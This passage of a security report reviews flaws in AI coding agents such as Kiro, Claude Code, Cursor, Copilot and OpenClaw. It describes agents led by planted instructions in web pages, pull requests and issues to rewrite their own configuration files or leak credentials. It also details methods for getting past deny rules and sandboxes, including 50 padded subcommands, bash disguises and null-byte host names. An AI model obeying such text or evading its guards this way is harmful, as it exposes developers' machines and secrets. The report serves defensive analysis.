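3. The model uses its file-writing tool to add the attacker's server to `mcp.json`. Kiro doesn't ask for approval.
4. Kiro reloads the file and starts the server, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

The demonstration code sent a test address only the computer's name, the user's name and the type of operating system. A real attacker could have used the same access to steal source code or credentials.

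In some runs, Kiro warned that the MCP configuration had changed and asked for approval. But it reloaded the file whatever the developer clicked, so a developer who refused would reasonably have believed that the refusal had worked.

Fishbein reports that the attack succeeded within one or two attempts, but doesn't give a success rate. The request in her demonstration explicitly told Kiro to follow the page's instructions, which makes the model's behaviour less surprising. The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026) describes the trigger as a request to summarise a page. Fishbein thinks such a request would also work, but her published demonstration doesn't test it. The wording of the request affects how often the model would be fooled, but it doesn't affect the fault in the harness, which let the change through once the model had proposed it.

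The Hacker News traces the attack to the limits of the 2025 fix, which didn't cover Autopilot, the mode Intezer's attack used. The 2025 fix was therefore an incomplete fix, as defined earlier. There is no reason to call the flaw a regression, because nobody has identified a version before the 2026 repair in which the default mode protected `mcp.json`.

The two attacks differ slightly in where the file was. Rehberger had advised AWS to move sensitive options, such as the list of trusted commands, out of the project folder and into the user's profile. That would help against a malicious project that comes with its own settings. But the `mcp.json` in Fishbein's attack was already in the user's home folder, and Kiro's write tool could change it.

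### One CVE for three reports

CVE-2026-10591 is a different Kiro flaw from the one Intezer disclosed in July, though the two have been confused. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes an attack through `tasks.json`, a file that Kiro inherited from Microsoft's editor VS Code. The file can list commands for the editor to run whenever somebody opens the project. Kiro's agent could write to it without approval, so a planted command would run the next time the developer opened the folder. The editor asks only once whether to trust a project, and the agent can change the file after that.

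Kalendarov and colleagues work for Cymulate, which sells simulated attacks for testing defences and has added these attacks to its product. AWS confirmed their finding in its 2 June bulletin, *CVE-2026-10591* (2026). It wrote that "remote unauthenticated actors" might exploit the flaw, a more serious assessment than its remark about local access the year before.

| Reported to AWS | Reported by | File the agent could change | Fix | CVE |
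|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | Rehberger (Embrace The Red) | List of trusted commands; `mcp.json` | 0.1.42, in Supervised mode only | None |
| 2 February 2026 | Kalendarov and colleagues | `tasks.json` | 0.11 | CVE-2026-10591 |
| 11 February 2026 | Fishbein and Segal | `mcp.json` | Confirmed in 0.11.130 | None |

On 3 April AWS told Intezer that the latest release contained the fix for `mcp.json`, but it didn't name the version. Fishbein tested version 0.11.130 herself and found that the attack failed. According to her, Amazon decided against issuing a CVE. The Hacker News asked AWS why but had no answer by publication. Without a CVE for this flaw, a company that relied on a vulnerability scanner would have heard of only one of the three reports. Intezer reported no criminal use of the flaw, and it did not establish whether Kiro's separate command-line and web versions shared it.

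### How Kiro now protects these files

The 2026 fix added protected paths. Kiro's *Privacy and security* documentation, as of May 2026, lists eight patterns, which cover the VS Code settings folder, the files of the version-control system Git, `mcp.json` and a few others. In both Autopilot and Supervised mode, Kiro must get the developer's approval before the agent writes to a matching file.

For settings files, asking the developer before the write is much safer than asking afterwards. In Supervised mode, Kiro saves ordinary changes to disk immediately, asks the developer to review them at the end of the agent's turn, and restores the old files if the developer rejects them. That works for source code, which usually does nothing until somebody runs it. It would fail for `mcp.json`, because Kiro could start the attacker's program before the review began, and restoring the file would not undo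 what the program had done. Kiro's documentation now warns that Supervised mode is "a code review workflow, not a security control".

Kiro's list of protected paths covers only known dangers. If a future version of Kiro takes commands from a new file, the agent will be able to write to that file freely until somebody adds it to the list. Shell commands have separate approval rules, so a developer who has told Kiro to trust a broad class of commands may have given the agent another way to change a protected file.

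Kiro 1.0, the release that followed, goes further by letting a single rule cover every tool with the same ability. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* explains that owners of older versions had to set limits separately for each tool. To keep the agent from reading a file of passwords, an owner had to forbid this for every tool that could read files, and forgetting one left a gap. If the owner of the new version sets no rules, the agent may read the project's files and run Git commands that change nothing, but it must ask before doing anything else. Kiro also stores each project's rules outside the project folder, so a downloaded project can't supply its own rules.

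Each extra question interrupts the developer, who can save an answer as "always allow". The developer can also turn on the "approve for me" setting, which lets Kiro decide whether to allow an action when no other rule applies. A model's judgement then replaces the developer's, as in Claude Code's automatic mode.

### The same mistake in Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had a more direct version of the problem. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger describes a VS Code setting that turned off all confirmation requests. The setting was experimental, but every ordinary installation included it, and Copilot could switch it on by editing a file in the project. After that, the agent could run commands and browse the web without asking. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, and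 fixed it (CVE-2025-53773) in its August updates.

When Microsoft asked Rehberger what else he knew, he pointed to `tasks.json` and the list of MCP servers. His post disclosed both risks in VS Code months before Cymulate and Intezer reported them in Kiro, which AWS built on the same foundation. He also warned that developers often run several agents in the same project, so one agent may be able to rewrite another's settings. A vendor can't prevent this by protecting only its own product's files.

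Microsoft's staff thought it was too early to rely on a model to refuse such edits. The Stack reported that Michael Stepankin, a GitHub researcher, could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model he tried. He concluded that developers still had to watch what the agent did.

Cursor, another code editor with an agent, asked for approval before the agent edited a dotfile, a type of file that usually holds settings. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, versions before 1.3.9 did not ask when the agent created a new one. In a project without an MCP file, planted text could make the agent create one that ran the attacker's program. Aim Labs, the team behind EchoLeak, found the flaw. Cursor pointed out in an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek that an attacker would need a separate prompt injection to exploit it, but the approval was there to guard against such injections.

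Anthropic made a similar omission in Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox was supposed to stop commands from changing the agent's settings, and it made one of the project's two settings files read-only. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the other file had no protection if it didn't exist when Claude Code started. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at set moments, such as the start of a session. When Claude Code restarted, those hooks ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-25725, in version 2.1.2. An attacker could exploit it only with code already running in the sandbox, but the sandbox was meant to contain such code.

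Cursor protected settings files with an approval prompt and Anthropic used the operating system, but neither protected a file properly until it existed. Both products would have passed a test that only tried to change an existing settings file. Testing also has to cover a new project with no settings file.

An approval prompt may appear at the right moment but name the wrong file. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports on research by the security vendor Wiz into symbolic links, files that point to other files. A malicious project can contain a harmlessly named link to an agent's settings. In Wiz's test, Claude Code identified the link's true target as the Claude settings file in its reasoning, but the approval prompt mentioned only an edit to "project settings.json".

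Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the edit. The argument about approval is weak, because the user approved a change to a different file from the one the agent was about to change. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the same behaviour in their products as a serious flaw and fixed it. Anthropic added a warning around the time Wiz published, and Claude Code has followed links to their real target since at least version 2.1.173.

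Some files that determine what runs don't look like settings. Kalendarov and colleagues found that the agent in Cursor's command-line tool for Windows could save a program in the project folder under a name that made Cursor run it later. Cursor closed the report after eight days, arguing that findings which require a malicious program on the machine "lack an attack vector". Cymulate replied that the agent's own write tool puts the program there, and still listed the command-line tool as vulnerable in June 2026.

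### OpenClaw's three fixes in April 2026

Kiro's agent changed its settings with a general file-writing tool. OpenClaw's developers gave the model a dedicated settings tool, so an owner can ask the agent in a chat to reconfigure itself. The tool is part of the gateway, the central program that connects the model to chat services and other tools. It has two operations, `config.patch` and `config.apply`, and OpenClaw offers it only in the owner's sessions.

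That condition doesn't keep planted text out. An owner may ask the agent to read an email from a stranger, and the model then has access to both the email and the settings tool. OpenClaw's developers had to block the changes an attacker would want while still letting the model make the ones an owner would want. They needed three releases to reach the current design.

Version 2026.4.14, released on 14 April, made the gateway reject any attempt by the model to turn on certain dangerous options, including one that disables the check on which devices may connect. Previously, a message could cause the model to turn off that check, and the gateway would carry out the change like any other. The update left the options on where they were already on, and administrators could still set them by hand. These details are second-hand, because Claw Times based its description of the release on another site's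 analysis.

Version 2026.4.20 widened the guard. Its developers' advisory, published in the same database as OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), lists what the guard had failed to cover until then:

- the sandbox policy
- which plugins are active
- how the gateway authenticates and encrypts connections
- where hooks send their data
- the list of MCP servers
- the rules against contacting internal network addresses
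- the protections for the file system.

A deceived model could have changed the sandbox policy and turned off the sandbox meant to contain it. The list of MCP servers is the same kind of setting that made Kiro vulnerable.

The developers also had to protect settings that could be changed in more than one way. In OpenClaw, an owner can set a value for all agents or override it for one, and some settings are lists in which a user can change a single entry. The previous guard didn't fully cover these changes, so a setting could be protected from a change made one way but not another.

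Version 2026.4.23 replaced this approach. OSV's advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the guard relied on a hand-maintained deny list, which had not kept up as the configuration grew. The settings still exposed included some that affect command execution, credential forwarding and the agent's memory. They again included encryption and hook settings, which suggests that the wider list in 2026.4.20 had covered only part of those areas. A deceived model could save changes to any of these settings, and the changes would survive a restart.

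The developers rated the flaw fixed in 2026.4.20 as medium (6.0) and the one fixed in 2026.4.23 as high (8.8), but the scores come from different versions of the scoring system. The later CVE record, OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.23* (2026), gives the second flaw 7.7 on the version that produced the 6.0, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Both flaws require access to the owner-only tool. The developers still kept the high rating because OpenClaw's security model treats the agent as untrusted, and this guard is the boundary between the agent and the owner's configuration.

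### Ten sensitive settings, then thirteen

A deny list can become wrong without anybody changing it. Suppose an agent has 30 settings, 10 of them sensitive, and its developers write a deny list with all 10. On that day, the list is correct. An allowlist of, say, 5 harmless settings that the agent has a good reason to change would also be correct, since it would contain no sensitive settings.

The next release adds 8 settings, of which 3 are sensitive, and nobody updates either list.

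| | Deny list | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive settings protected before the release | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive settings protected after the release | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| New harmless settings the agent can change | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The deny list now misses 3 sensitive settings, although every line in it is still correct. The allowlist misses none because it fails closed, meaning the gateway refuses any change that the list doesn't mention. As a result, the gateway also wrongly refuses changes to the 5 harmless new settings.

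Careful developers leave fewer gaps in a deny list, but the gaps accumulate. If each release adds 3 sensitive settings and the developers remember to list 9 out of every 10, after ten releases they can expect to have missed 3 of 30. A setting that can also be changed for a single agent needs a second entry, which they can also forget.

People are also more likely to notice mistakes in an allowlist than in a deny list. If the agent refuses to change a harmless setting, its owner will complain, and the developers can add the setting to the list. Nobody will complain about a sensitive setting missing from a deny list if the agent hasn't changed it, so the gap may remain until a researcher or an attacker looks for it.

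### What the allowlist costs and what it leaves open

Since version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw's agent can use these two operations to change only a narrow set of prompt and model options and the rules for when it responds to a mention of its name. Owners can no longer have the agent add an MCP server or turn on a plugin through this tool, and have to change the configuration another way. That is a real loss for people who chose OpenClaw because they could run it by chatting. But most owners rarely change these settings, and the inconvenience seems small compared with the risk that an email could change them.

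An allowlist also works only while its entries stay narrow. If developers permit a whole group of settings, the agent can automatically change any setting they later add to that group. An entry for all model settings, for example, would include any future option that determines which company's server receives the owner's prompts. OpenClaw's advisory describes the permitted options as narrow but doesn't list them.

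Even the permitted options may be useful to an attacker. A deceived model can still save changes to some of its prompt settings, and these changes might affect how it behaves in later conversations. This is another reason not to rely on rules written in a prompt.

The guard also covers only the two operations that it checks. OSV's *OpenClaw* describes an earlier flaw that shows the risk. The gateway let only administrators make certain changes through `config.patch`, but a separate chat command could save changes to the list of people allowed to contact the agent without repeating the check. A user with lesser rights could use that command instead. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.24. The flaw involved a logged-in user and no prompt injection, but a model with a shell or a general file-writing tool might likewise reach the configuration file without using the settings tool. The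 sandbox and file permissions have to prevent that.

The developers verified the allowlist in 2026.4.23 and made no promise in their advisory about later releases. Owners of newer versions should look for more recent advisories on the gateway's configuration tool, and should not search only by CVE number, because CVE records can lag behind advisories. The advisory for 2026.4.20 appeared on 25 April and the one for 2026.4.23 on 5 May, but the database didn't publish the corresponding CVE records, including OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.20* (2026), until 11 May. Updating may also not undo a setting that an attacker has already changed.

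## Claude Code: a deny list and a network sandbox that failed without warning

OpenClaw's deny list failed because its developers had left settings off it. In Claude Code, even a complete deny list could fail, because the harness didn't check commands against it if they were too long. Claude Code's network sandbox has also failed, in one case for the owners who had chosen its strictest setting.

### Fifty harmless commands and a forbidden one

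Developers often join several shell commands on one line, for example to compile, test and package a program. Claude Code splits such a line into subcommands and checks each one against the owner's rules. Without this step, an attacker could evade a deny rule by putting a permitted command before the forbidden one.

The security company Adversa AI found a limit to this checking after Claude Code's source code leaked. According to its *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, published on 2 April 2026, long commands had been freezing the interface because the harness analysed every subcommand separately, so Anthropic's engineers capped the analysis at 50 subcommands. Above that number, the harness skipped the individual checks, including the deny rules, and asked the user for a general approval. The engineers explained in a code comment that legitimate commands are never that long, and that asking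 is a safe default when the program can't prove a command is safe.

Asking for approval is a safe default for a command that no rule covers, but it is less safe than refusing when the owner has forbidden the command.

Adversa demonstrated the difference with two tests. It set a deny rule for `curl`, a program that sends and fetches data over the network. When asked to run `curl` alone, Claude Code refused. Adversa then put 50 copies of a command that does nothing in front of the same `curl` command, for a total of 51 subcommands. This time Claude Code asked whether to proceed, and `curl` would run if the user agreed.

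The refusal in the first test included an assurance that the rule would apply regardless of the other commands in the line. Adversa treats this as a broken promise by the product, but the assurance reads more like the model's own explanation. A model can be wrong about what its harness does, so owners shouldn't rely on an agent's description of its own restrictions.

The leaked code also contained a stricter version of the parser, the component that splits a line into its parts. This version checked the deny rules before falling back to the general question. Adversa reports that Anthropic had written and tested it but hadn't enabled it in public builds, so customers were still running the older one.

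Adversa proposed several repairs. The simplest was to refuse every line above the cap, which would also block long but legitimate builds. Adversa preferred to check all subcommands against the deny list first and cap only the slower analysis that follows. It points out that the first check takes little computation, which weakens the claim in its own headline that the cost of tokens caused the flaw. Ordinary code does this check without using the model, and the internal ticket that Adversa cites is about a frozen interface.

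### What the user was still asked

The user did get some warning, although Adversa calls the failure silent. The approval request stated that the line had 51 subcommands, "too many to safety-check individually", but didn't mention that one of them matched a deny rule. A user who had forbidden `curl` might reasonably assume that the harness would have refused the line if it contained `curl`.

An attacker could exploit that assumption through a downloaded project. Claude Code loads a file of notes called `CLAUDE.md` from the project folder. In Adversa's scenario, the attacker's file lists more than 50 plausible build steps, and a late one sends the developer's private keys to an outside server. The developer asks Claude Code to build the project and approves the long command. Large projects can have that many steps, so the length alone may not look suspicious.

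But Adversa's two tests started with a direct request to run the command, so they don't measure how often a model would turn planted build steps into one line of 51 parts. If the model ran the steps in several shorter lines, the harness would check each of them and the deny rule would work.

Adversa also claims that the harness approves the request automatically in unattended runs, such as jobs on a build server. Adversa doesn't demonstrate such a run, and says elsewhere in the report that the request may block the job instead, which would stop the attack. The result probably depends on how the owner starts Claude Code. A session that skips approval requests would be the most exposed, because a deny rule may be one of the few limits left.

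In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that makes Claude Code refuse any tool call that would otherwise wait for approval. With this setting on, a general request like the one at 51 subcommands should end in a refusal.

### Whether earlier versions enforced the rule

Adversa's account implies a regression, since it describes a harness that checked every subcommand until a performance fix stopped it from doing so. One entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* fits this. Version 2.1.73, released on 11 March 2026, fixed freezes and "100% CPU loops" that occurred when Claude Code asked for permission to run complex shell commands. That version may have introduced the cap, but the entry doesn't mention one.

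Adversa published no test of a version from before the cap, so a regression is likely but unproven.

Going back to a version from before the cap would be a poor remedy, even if those versions did check every subcommand, because it would bring back two faults that later versions fixed. Version 2.1.72 fixed deny rules that didn't apply "to all command forms", and 2.1.74 fixed a fault that let a user's own allow rules override an organisation's rules about when to ask for approval.

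### Did version 2.1.90 fix it?

On 4 April, Adversa added a note to its report saying that Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, citing a phrase about "deny-rule degradation" in the release notes. The full notes, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, use this phrase in a list of fixes to the tool for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. But Adversa had found the cap in the code for Bash, the shell Claude Code normally uses on Linux and macOS.

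The notes therefore don't confirm a fix for Bash, but Anthropic may still have made one, since it has repaired security flaws without listing them. Owners can check their version by repeating Adversa's second test with a harmless command on the deny list.

Anthropic fixed other gaps in the deny rules that month. Matins (2026), a digest of Claude Code releases, lists three rounds of changes. Versions 2.1.97 and 2.1.98 covered commands that start by setting a variable, among other forms. Version 2.1.113 made deny rules match commands launched by another program, such as `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. It also stopped an allow rule for `find`, a file-search program, from automatically approving its options for deleting files and running other programs.

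The work continued in November, when Anthropic extended its checks on the copy and move commands to cover commands that include the program's full path. A rule that an owner wrote in March may be stronger today without any edits, but it was weaker at the time than the owner probably thought.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that a deny rule for a shell command is not a security boundary around the program it names. That warning is fair for `sudo` and unusual spellings, but it is a weaker defence of the cap, because the `curl` command in Adversa's test had its ordinary form and the harness had refused it a moment before.

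### A guard on one tool but not another

A harness can also check one tool properly and leave another unguarded. Microsoft had this problem with its MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies store code and manage software projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The instructions could make a reviewer's agent fetch sensitive information using the reviewer's permissions. Microsoft had guarded some of the server's tools but not the one the attack used.

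Microsoft found a similar inconsistency in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically on GitHub projects. Build systems often pass passwords and access keys to programs as environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets*, Anthropic removed such values from the Bash tool's environment, but the file-reading tool could open system files that exposed sensitive data. A GitHub comment could contain instructions to open them.

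In both products, the guard could work correctly on the tool it covered while another tool left the data exposed. Testing has to start from the data or action that needs protection and try every tool that can reach it.

Kiro 1.0 deals with this by letting one rule cover all tools with the same ability. Anthropic has closed some of the gaps in Claude Code one at a time. For example, Claude Code's Monitor tool can watch a network connection, and since November 2026 a rule that denies every Bash command has covered that connection too.

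### Guards that check a different command from the one that runs

In Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey of eleven open-source agents as of May 2026, the main problem is that the guard checks a command before Bash rewrites it. Many agents compare a proposed command with a list of dangerous patterns, then pass it to Bash. Bash removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any nested commands before running the result. A command can therefore match none of the patterns and still turn into a forbidden one.

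Adversa tried five kinds of disguise. Some hide the name of a forbidden program, for instance by splitting it with quotation marks or encoding it. Others avoid the forbidden program and use an ordinary one that has a destructive option. The researchers loaded each agent's guard from its source code and gave it the disguised commands. When a command got through, they ran the complete agent with a real model and checked whether a marker file had changed.

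Ten of the eleven agents were exploitable in at least one common configuration:

| Protection | Agents | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the raw text with forbidden patterns | 3 | All five kinds of disguise |
| Splits the text roughly as Bash does, then compares | 2 | Commands nested inside quotation marks; permitted programs with destructive options |
| Relies on a person to approve commands | 3 | Any command, once the owner turns on automatic approval |
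| Runs commands in a disposable container | 2 | Any command, once the owner switches to running on the host machine |
| Splits the text, examines nested commands and refuses a fixed list (Continue) | 1 | Nothing ran without approval in the default editor mode |

The guard in Goose, for example, let through 22 of 23 test commands. Cline, another agent, has an optional guard that splits the text first. It let through 8 of 13 commands with only a deny list, and 2 of the same 13 with an allowlist as well. The allowlist didn't remove the problem, because a permitted program can have dangerous options.

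Continue, the exception in the survey, splits the command as Bash would before examining it. If the command contains a variable, Continue asks the user, because the value could change the command's meaning. It also asks the user if a command sends its output to a program that would run it as code. It examines nested commands and never gives the outer command more freedom than the inner one. It refuses a fixed list of destructive commands even if the user has permitted them.

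In its default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 commands in Adversa's live test. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, because that mode skips the questions. Continue still refused the other 6 outright, which works even when nobody is watching. Relying on questions is also the weakness in Claude Code's response to long commands, because a question protects the owner only if somebody is there to answer it.

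Adversa states two limits of the survey. First, the model has to produce the dangerous command. The only model in the live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused a plain request to delete files but ran the same command when it appeared as a routine step in a project's build file. Other models may behave differently. Second, the command runs without a human decision only if the owner has turned on automatic execution or turned off the container. Adversa argues that both are common on build servers, and that in some agents a malicious project can turn on automatic execution through a settings file it includes.

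Adversa also has an interest in the result, since it recommends the kind of outside security testing it offers. But it names the agents and describes how it tested them, so other researchers can check the work. Its main technical point doesn't depend on the exact scores. A guard that compares only raw text can't reliably predict what Bash will run, however many patterns it has.

### An empty list that left the network open

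A sandbox should matter most when these checks fail. Claude Code's sandbox sends a command's network traffic through a proxy, a local program that allows connections only to permitted domains. If planted text causes the model to run a malicious command, the command can read a secret, but the isolation Anthropic promised in its announcement stops it from sending the secret to the attacker's server.

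According to Anthropic's documentation, an owner could block all network access by leaving the list of permitted domains empty. In the first versions of the sandbox, however, an empty list let commands connect to any address.

The mistake was that the harness used the same test to decide whether to restrict the network and whether to start the proxy. In both cases, it checked whether the list had at least one domain.

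| Owner's list of permitted domains | More than zero entries? | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three domains | Yes | Only those three allowed | Only those three allowed |
| One domain | Yes | Only that one allowed | Only that one allowed |
| Empty | No | Everything blocked | Everything allowed |

When the list of permitted domains is empty, the sandbox doesn't need a proxy, because there are no permitted connections to pass on, but it still needs the network restriction. Shortening the list from three domains to one tightened the sandbox, as an owner would expect, but removing the last domain switched the restriction off. An owner who tested the sandbox with one permitted domain would have seen it work.

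The security researcher Aonan Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 November 2025, three days after someone else raised it on GitHub. Anthropic separated the two decisions in the code and released the fix in Claude Code 2.0.55 on 26 November. In Guan's tests, a forbidden connection succeeded in 2.0.54 and failed in 2.0.55, which is much better evidence of a repair than exists for the deny rules.

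According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan dates the exposure from 20 October, when the sandbox became generally available. The flaw was therefore not a regression, and there was no earlier safe version of the sandbox to go back to. For 37 days, the strictest network setting gave no protection. Someone reviewing the settings would have seen the empty list and judged it correct.

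### Two readings of one host name

Guan found a second flaw that had also existed since 20 October. It affected owners who permitted a whole group of addresses, such as every subdomain of google.com.

The proxy checked whether a requested host name ended in the permitted domain. An attacker could write a name consisting of their own server's host name, then a null byte, then the permitted domain. Much system software treats a null byte as the end of a text. The proxy read the whole name, found the permitted ending and approved the connection, but the operating system read only as far as the null byte and connected to the attacker's server.

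GuardFall's guards had the same kind of flaw in handling shell commands. Even an allowlist works only if the checker interprets a request the same way as the program that acts on it. The harness could reject host names that contain invalid characters, or connect using the exact name it checked.

Guan and Anthropic disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Guan says it lasted until version 2.1.90, in early April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found and fixed the flaw itself before Guan reported it on 3 April. By its account, the fix appeared in the sandbox library's public code on 27 March and reached users in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Anthropic marked Guan's report as a duplicate.

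The release notes don't settle the disagreement. The notes for 2.1.90 don't mention a sandbox fix, and Anthropic's online list of releases has no entry dated 31 March. Guan may have noticed the fix in 2.1.90 without testing 2.1.88. On either account, 2.1.90 and later versions are safe from this flaw.

By Anthropic's dates, the second flaw was present for 162 days. For the first 37 days, an empty list of domains also left the network open. Guan stresses that a sandbox bypass would be most useful to an attacker when combined with a prompt injection, which could make the agent collect credentials and other private data to send out.

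### Restrictions that lapsed for other reasons

Anthropic's 2026 release notes list several other cases in which a restriction didn't apply and the owner might not have noticed. Until March, Claude Code would run without its sandbox if the sandbox couldn't start. Anthropic then added `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, a setting that makes Claude Code stop with an error instead, but owners have to turn it on.

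Settings files could fail in a similar way. A formatting error in a file can prevent its permission rules from being applied, and in April Anthropic added a warning about this to the VS Code extension. In organisations that manage settings centrally, one invalid entry could silently switch off enforcement of all the others. claudekit, a third-party site that summarises Claude Code updates, lists the fix under version 2.1.166, released on 6 June. A reviewer could have read a long list of sensible restrictions in such a file when none of them was in force.

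One of these cases does look like a regression. On 4 April, Anthropic announced that it was "restoring" the Linux sandbox's block on Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. A helper program had been missing from some builds. The word "restoring" suggests that the block had once worked, though the notes don't give the version in which it stopped working.

Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before running a command outside the sandbox. Another fault in April allowed it to run the command without asking. Even a flawless sandbox would have made no difference, because the command never entered it. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.113.

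### Fixes that users didn't hear about

Anthropic fixed the empty-list flaw within days of Guan's report, but the release notes for 2.0.55 described a change to how the proxy looked up domain names and didn't mention security. Anthropic assigned CVE-2025-66479 to the sandbox library rather than Claude Code, reasoning that the fault was in the library. The CVE record rated the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10, which Guan considers too low for owners who had relied on the documented setting.

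Anthropic's reasoning about the library is technically correct, but it doesn't help many users. Guan says most people who use Claude Code have never heard of the library. A company searching for flaws in "Claude Code" could miss the record, and a scanner would find it only if it recognised the library inside the product. The second sandbox flaw received no CVE, and Guan found no mention of it in the release notes.

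Anthropic didn't handle every flaw this way. In February 2026, a flaw in Claude Code's deny rules received a CVE. The agent could use a symbolic link to read a file that the owner had forbidden it to read. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) says that users with automatic updates had already received the fix and advises everyone else to update. Anthropic could have published a similar notice for the sandbox flaws.

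Disclosing a flaw in installed software can show criminals how to attack people who haven't updated, because the fix doesn't reach everyone at once as a server-side patch does. This justifies delaying disclosure briefly, but not withholding it permanently. And by Anthropic's account, the code that repaired the second sandbox flaw was public for four days before the company shipped it. An attacker who followed the library's code could have worked out the flaw, while a customer who read only the release notes would not have known about it.

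In May 2026 Microsoft published CVE-2026-42826 to notify customers of a flaw in its hosted Azure DevOps service. ZeroPath, a security vendor, notes that Microsoft made the repair entirely on its own servers and that customers had nothing to install. Users of an old Claude Code version received no such notice, even though they needed to act.

Automatic updates protect most Claude Code users even when they don't know about a flaw. Users who pin a version, keeping it until they choose to change it, remain at risk. Companies do this to avoid untested changes. Without an advisory, these users have no particular reason to update quickly, and a vulnerability scanner will report their version as clean.

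An advisory also matters after the update, because installing 2.0.55 closed the sandbox but couldn't bring back anything already sent. An owner who knew that the sandbox had been open for 37 days could check old network logs, replace passwords and keys, and review the code that had run in that period. Guan complains that Claude Code users received "no notice afterwards that it had ever been off".

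### Bounties without advisories

Guan's other findings show the same silence at three companies. He attacked agents that work automatically on GitHub projects: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read text that outsiders can write. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes the attacks:

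- Against Anthropic's tool, Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request. The agent followed them and posted the output, including credentials, as a public comment.
- Against Google's, he added a false section of "trusted" content to an issue, the GitHub term for a bug report or request. The agent published its own access key.
- Against GitHub's, he hid instructions in a part of an issue that people don't see on the page but the agent reads. The attack began when a developer assigned the issue to the agent.

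Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. It raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 after confirming that the method could also steal GitHub access tokens, and paid him a $100 bounty in November. GitHub first replied that this was a known issue it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE, although Anthropic added security advice to the tool's documentation.

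The Next Web acknowledges that the industry has no settled way to disclose such flaws. If the problem is that a model follows planted text, there may be no fixed version to list in a CVE record, which is a reasonable objection to treating every successful injection as a separate software flaw. But Microsoft assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, which began with an injection, and users could at least learn from an imperfect record that their version lacks the latest defences. The objection also doesn't apply to the second sandbox flaw, which had an ordinary cause and a definite fix.

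### What the EU now requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act limits how much of this vendors can decide. It covers "products with digital elements", which include commercially supplied software that people install. It also covers a manufacturer's remote services if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. The Act would therefore probably cover an installed agent such as Claude Code and the hosted services it depends on. It generally would not cover a service that people use only through a website.

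Under the text that the EU adopted in 2024, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to the responsible national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents, with a month for the final report.

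These duties would probably not have required a notice about the 50-subcommand cap or either sandbox flaw. The Act defines active exploitation as use of a flaw by a malicious actor without the system owner's permission, and Adversa and Guan demonstrated the flaws on their own systems. A vendor that fixes a flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it does not have to report it under this rule.

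Another part of the Act deals with silent fixes more directly. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected product and what users should do. It may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update. This requirement applies from 11 December 2027.

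## Configuration review: what an audit of settings can see

An agent can be fully patched and still have more access than its owner intends. Finding this excess access requires a configuration review, which compares the agent's settings, permissions and connected tools with what the owner wants it to do. Software can do part of the review. OpenClaw includes a command for this, `openclaw security audit`, and its developers document the checks in detail.

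### What OpenClaw's audit looks for

In its ordinary form, the audit reads the configuration and the file system without changing anything, according to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*. With the option `--deep`, it also tries to contact the running gateway and scans the code of plugins and skills, two kinds of add-on. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists more than a hundred possible findings. These are typical:

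| Area | Finding | Severity | Repaired automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Other machines can connect without a password or token | Critical | No |
| Senders | Anyone can send the agent a direct message | Critical | No |
| Tools | File-writing tools are off, but shell commands can still change files | Warning | No |
| Sandbox | The owner has configured a container, but the sandbox is off | Warning | No |
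| File permissions | Other users of the machine can change the configuration file | Critical | Yes |

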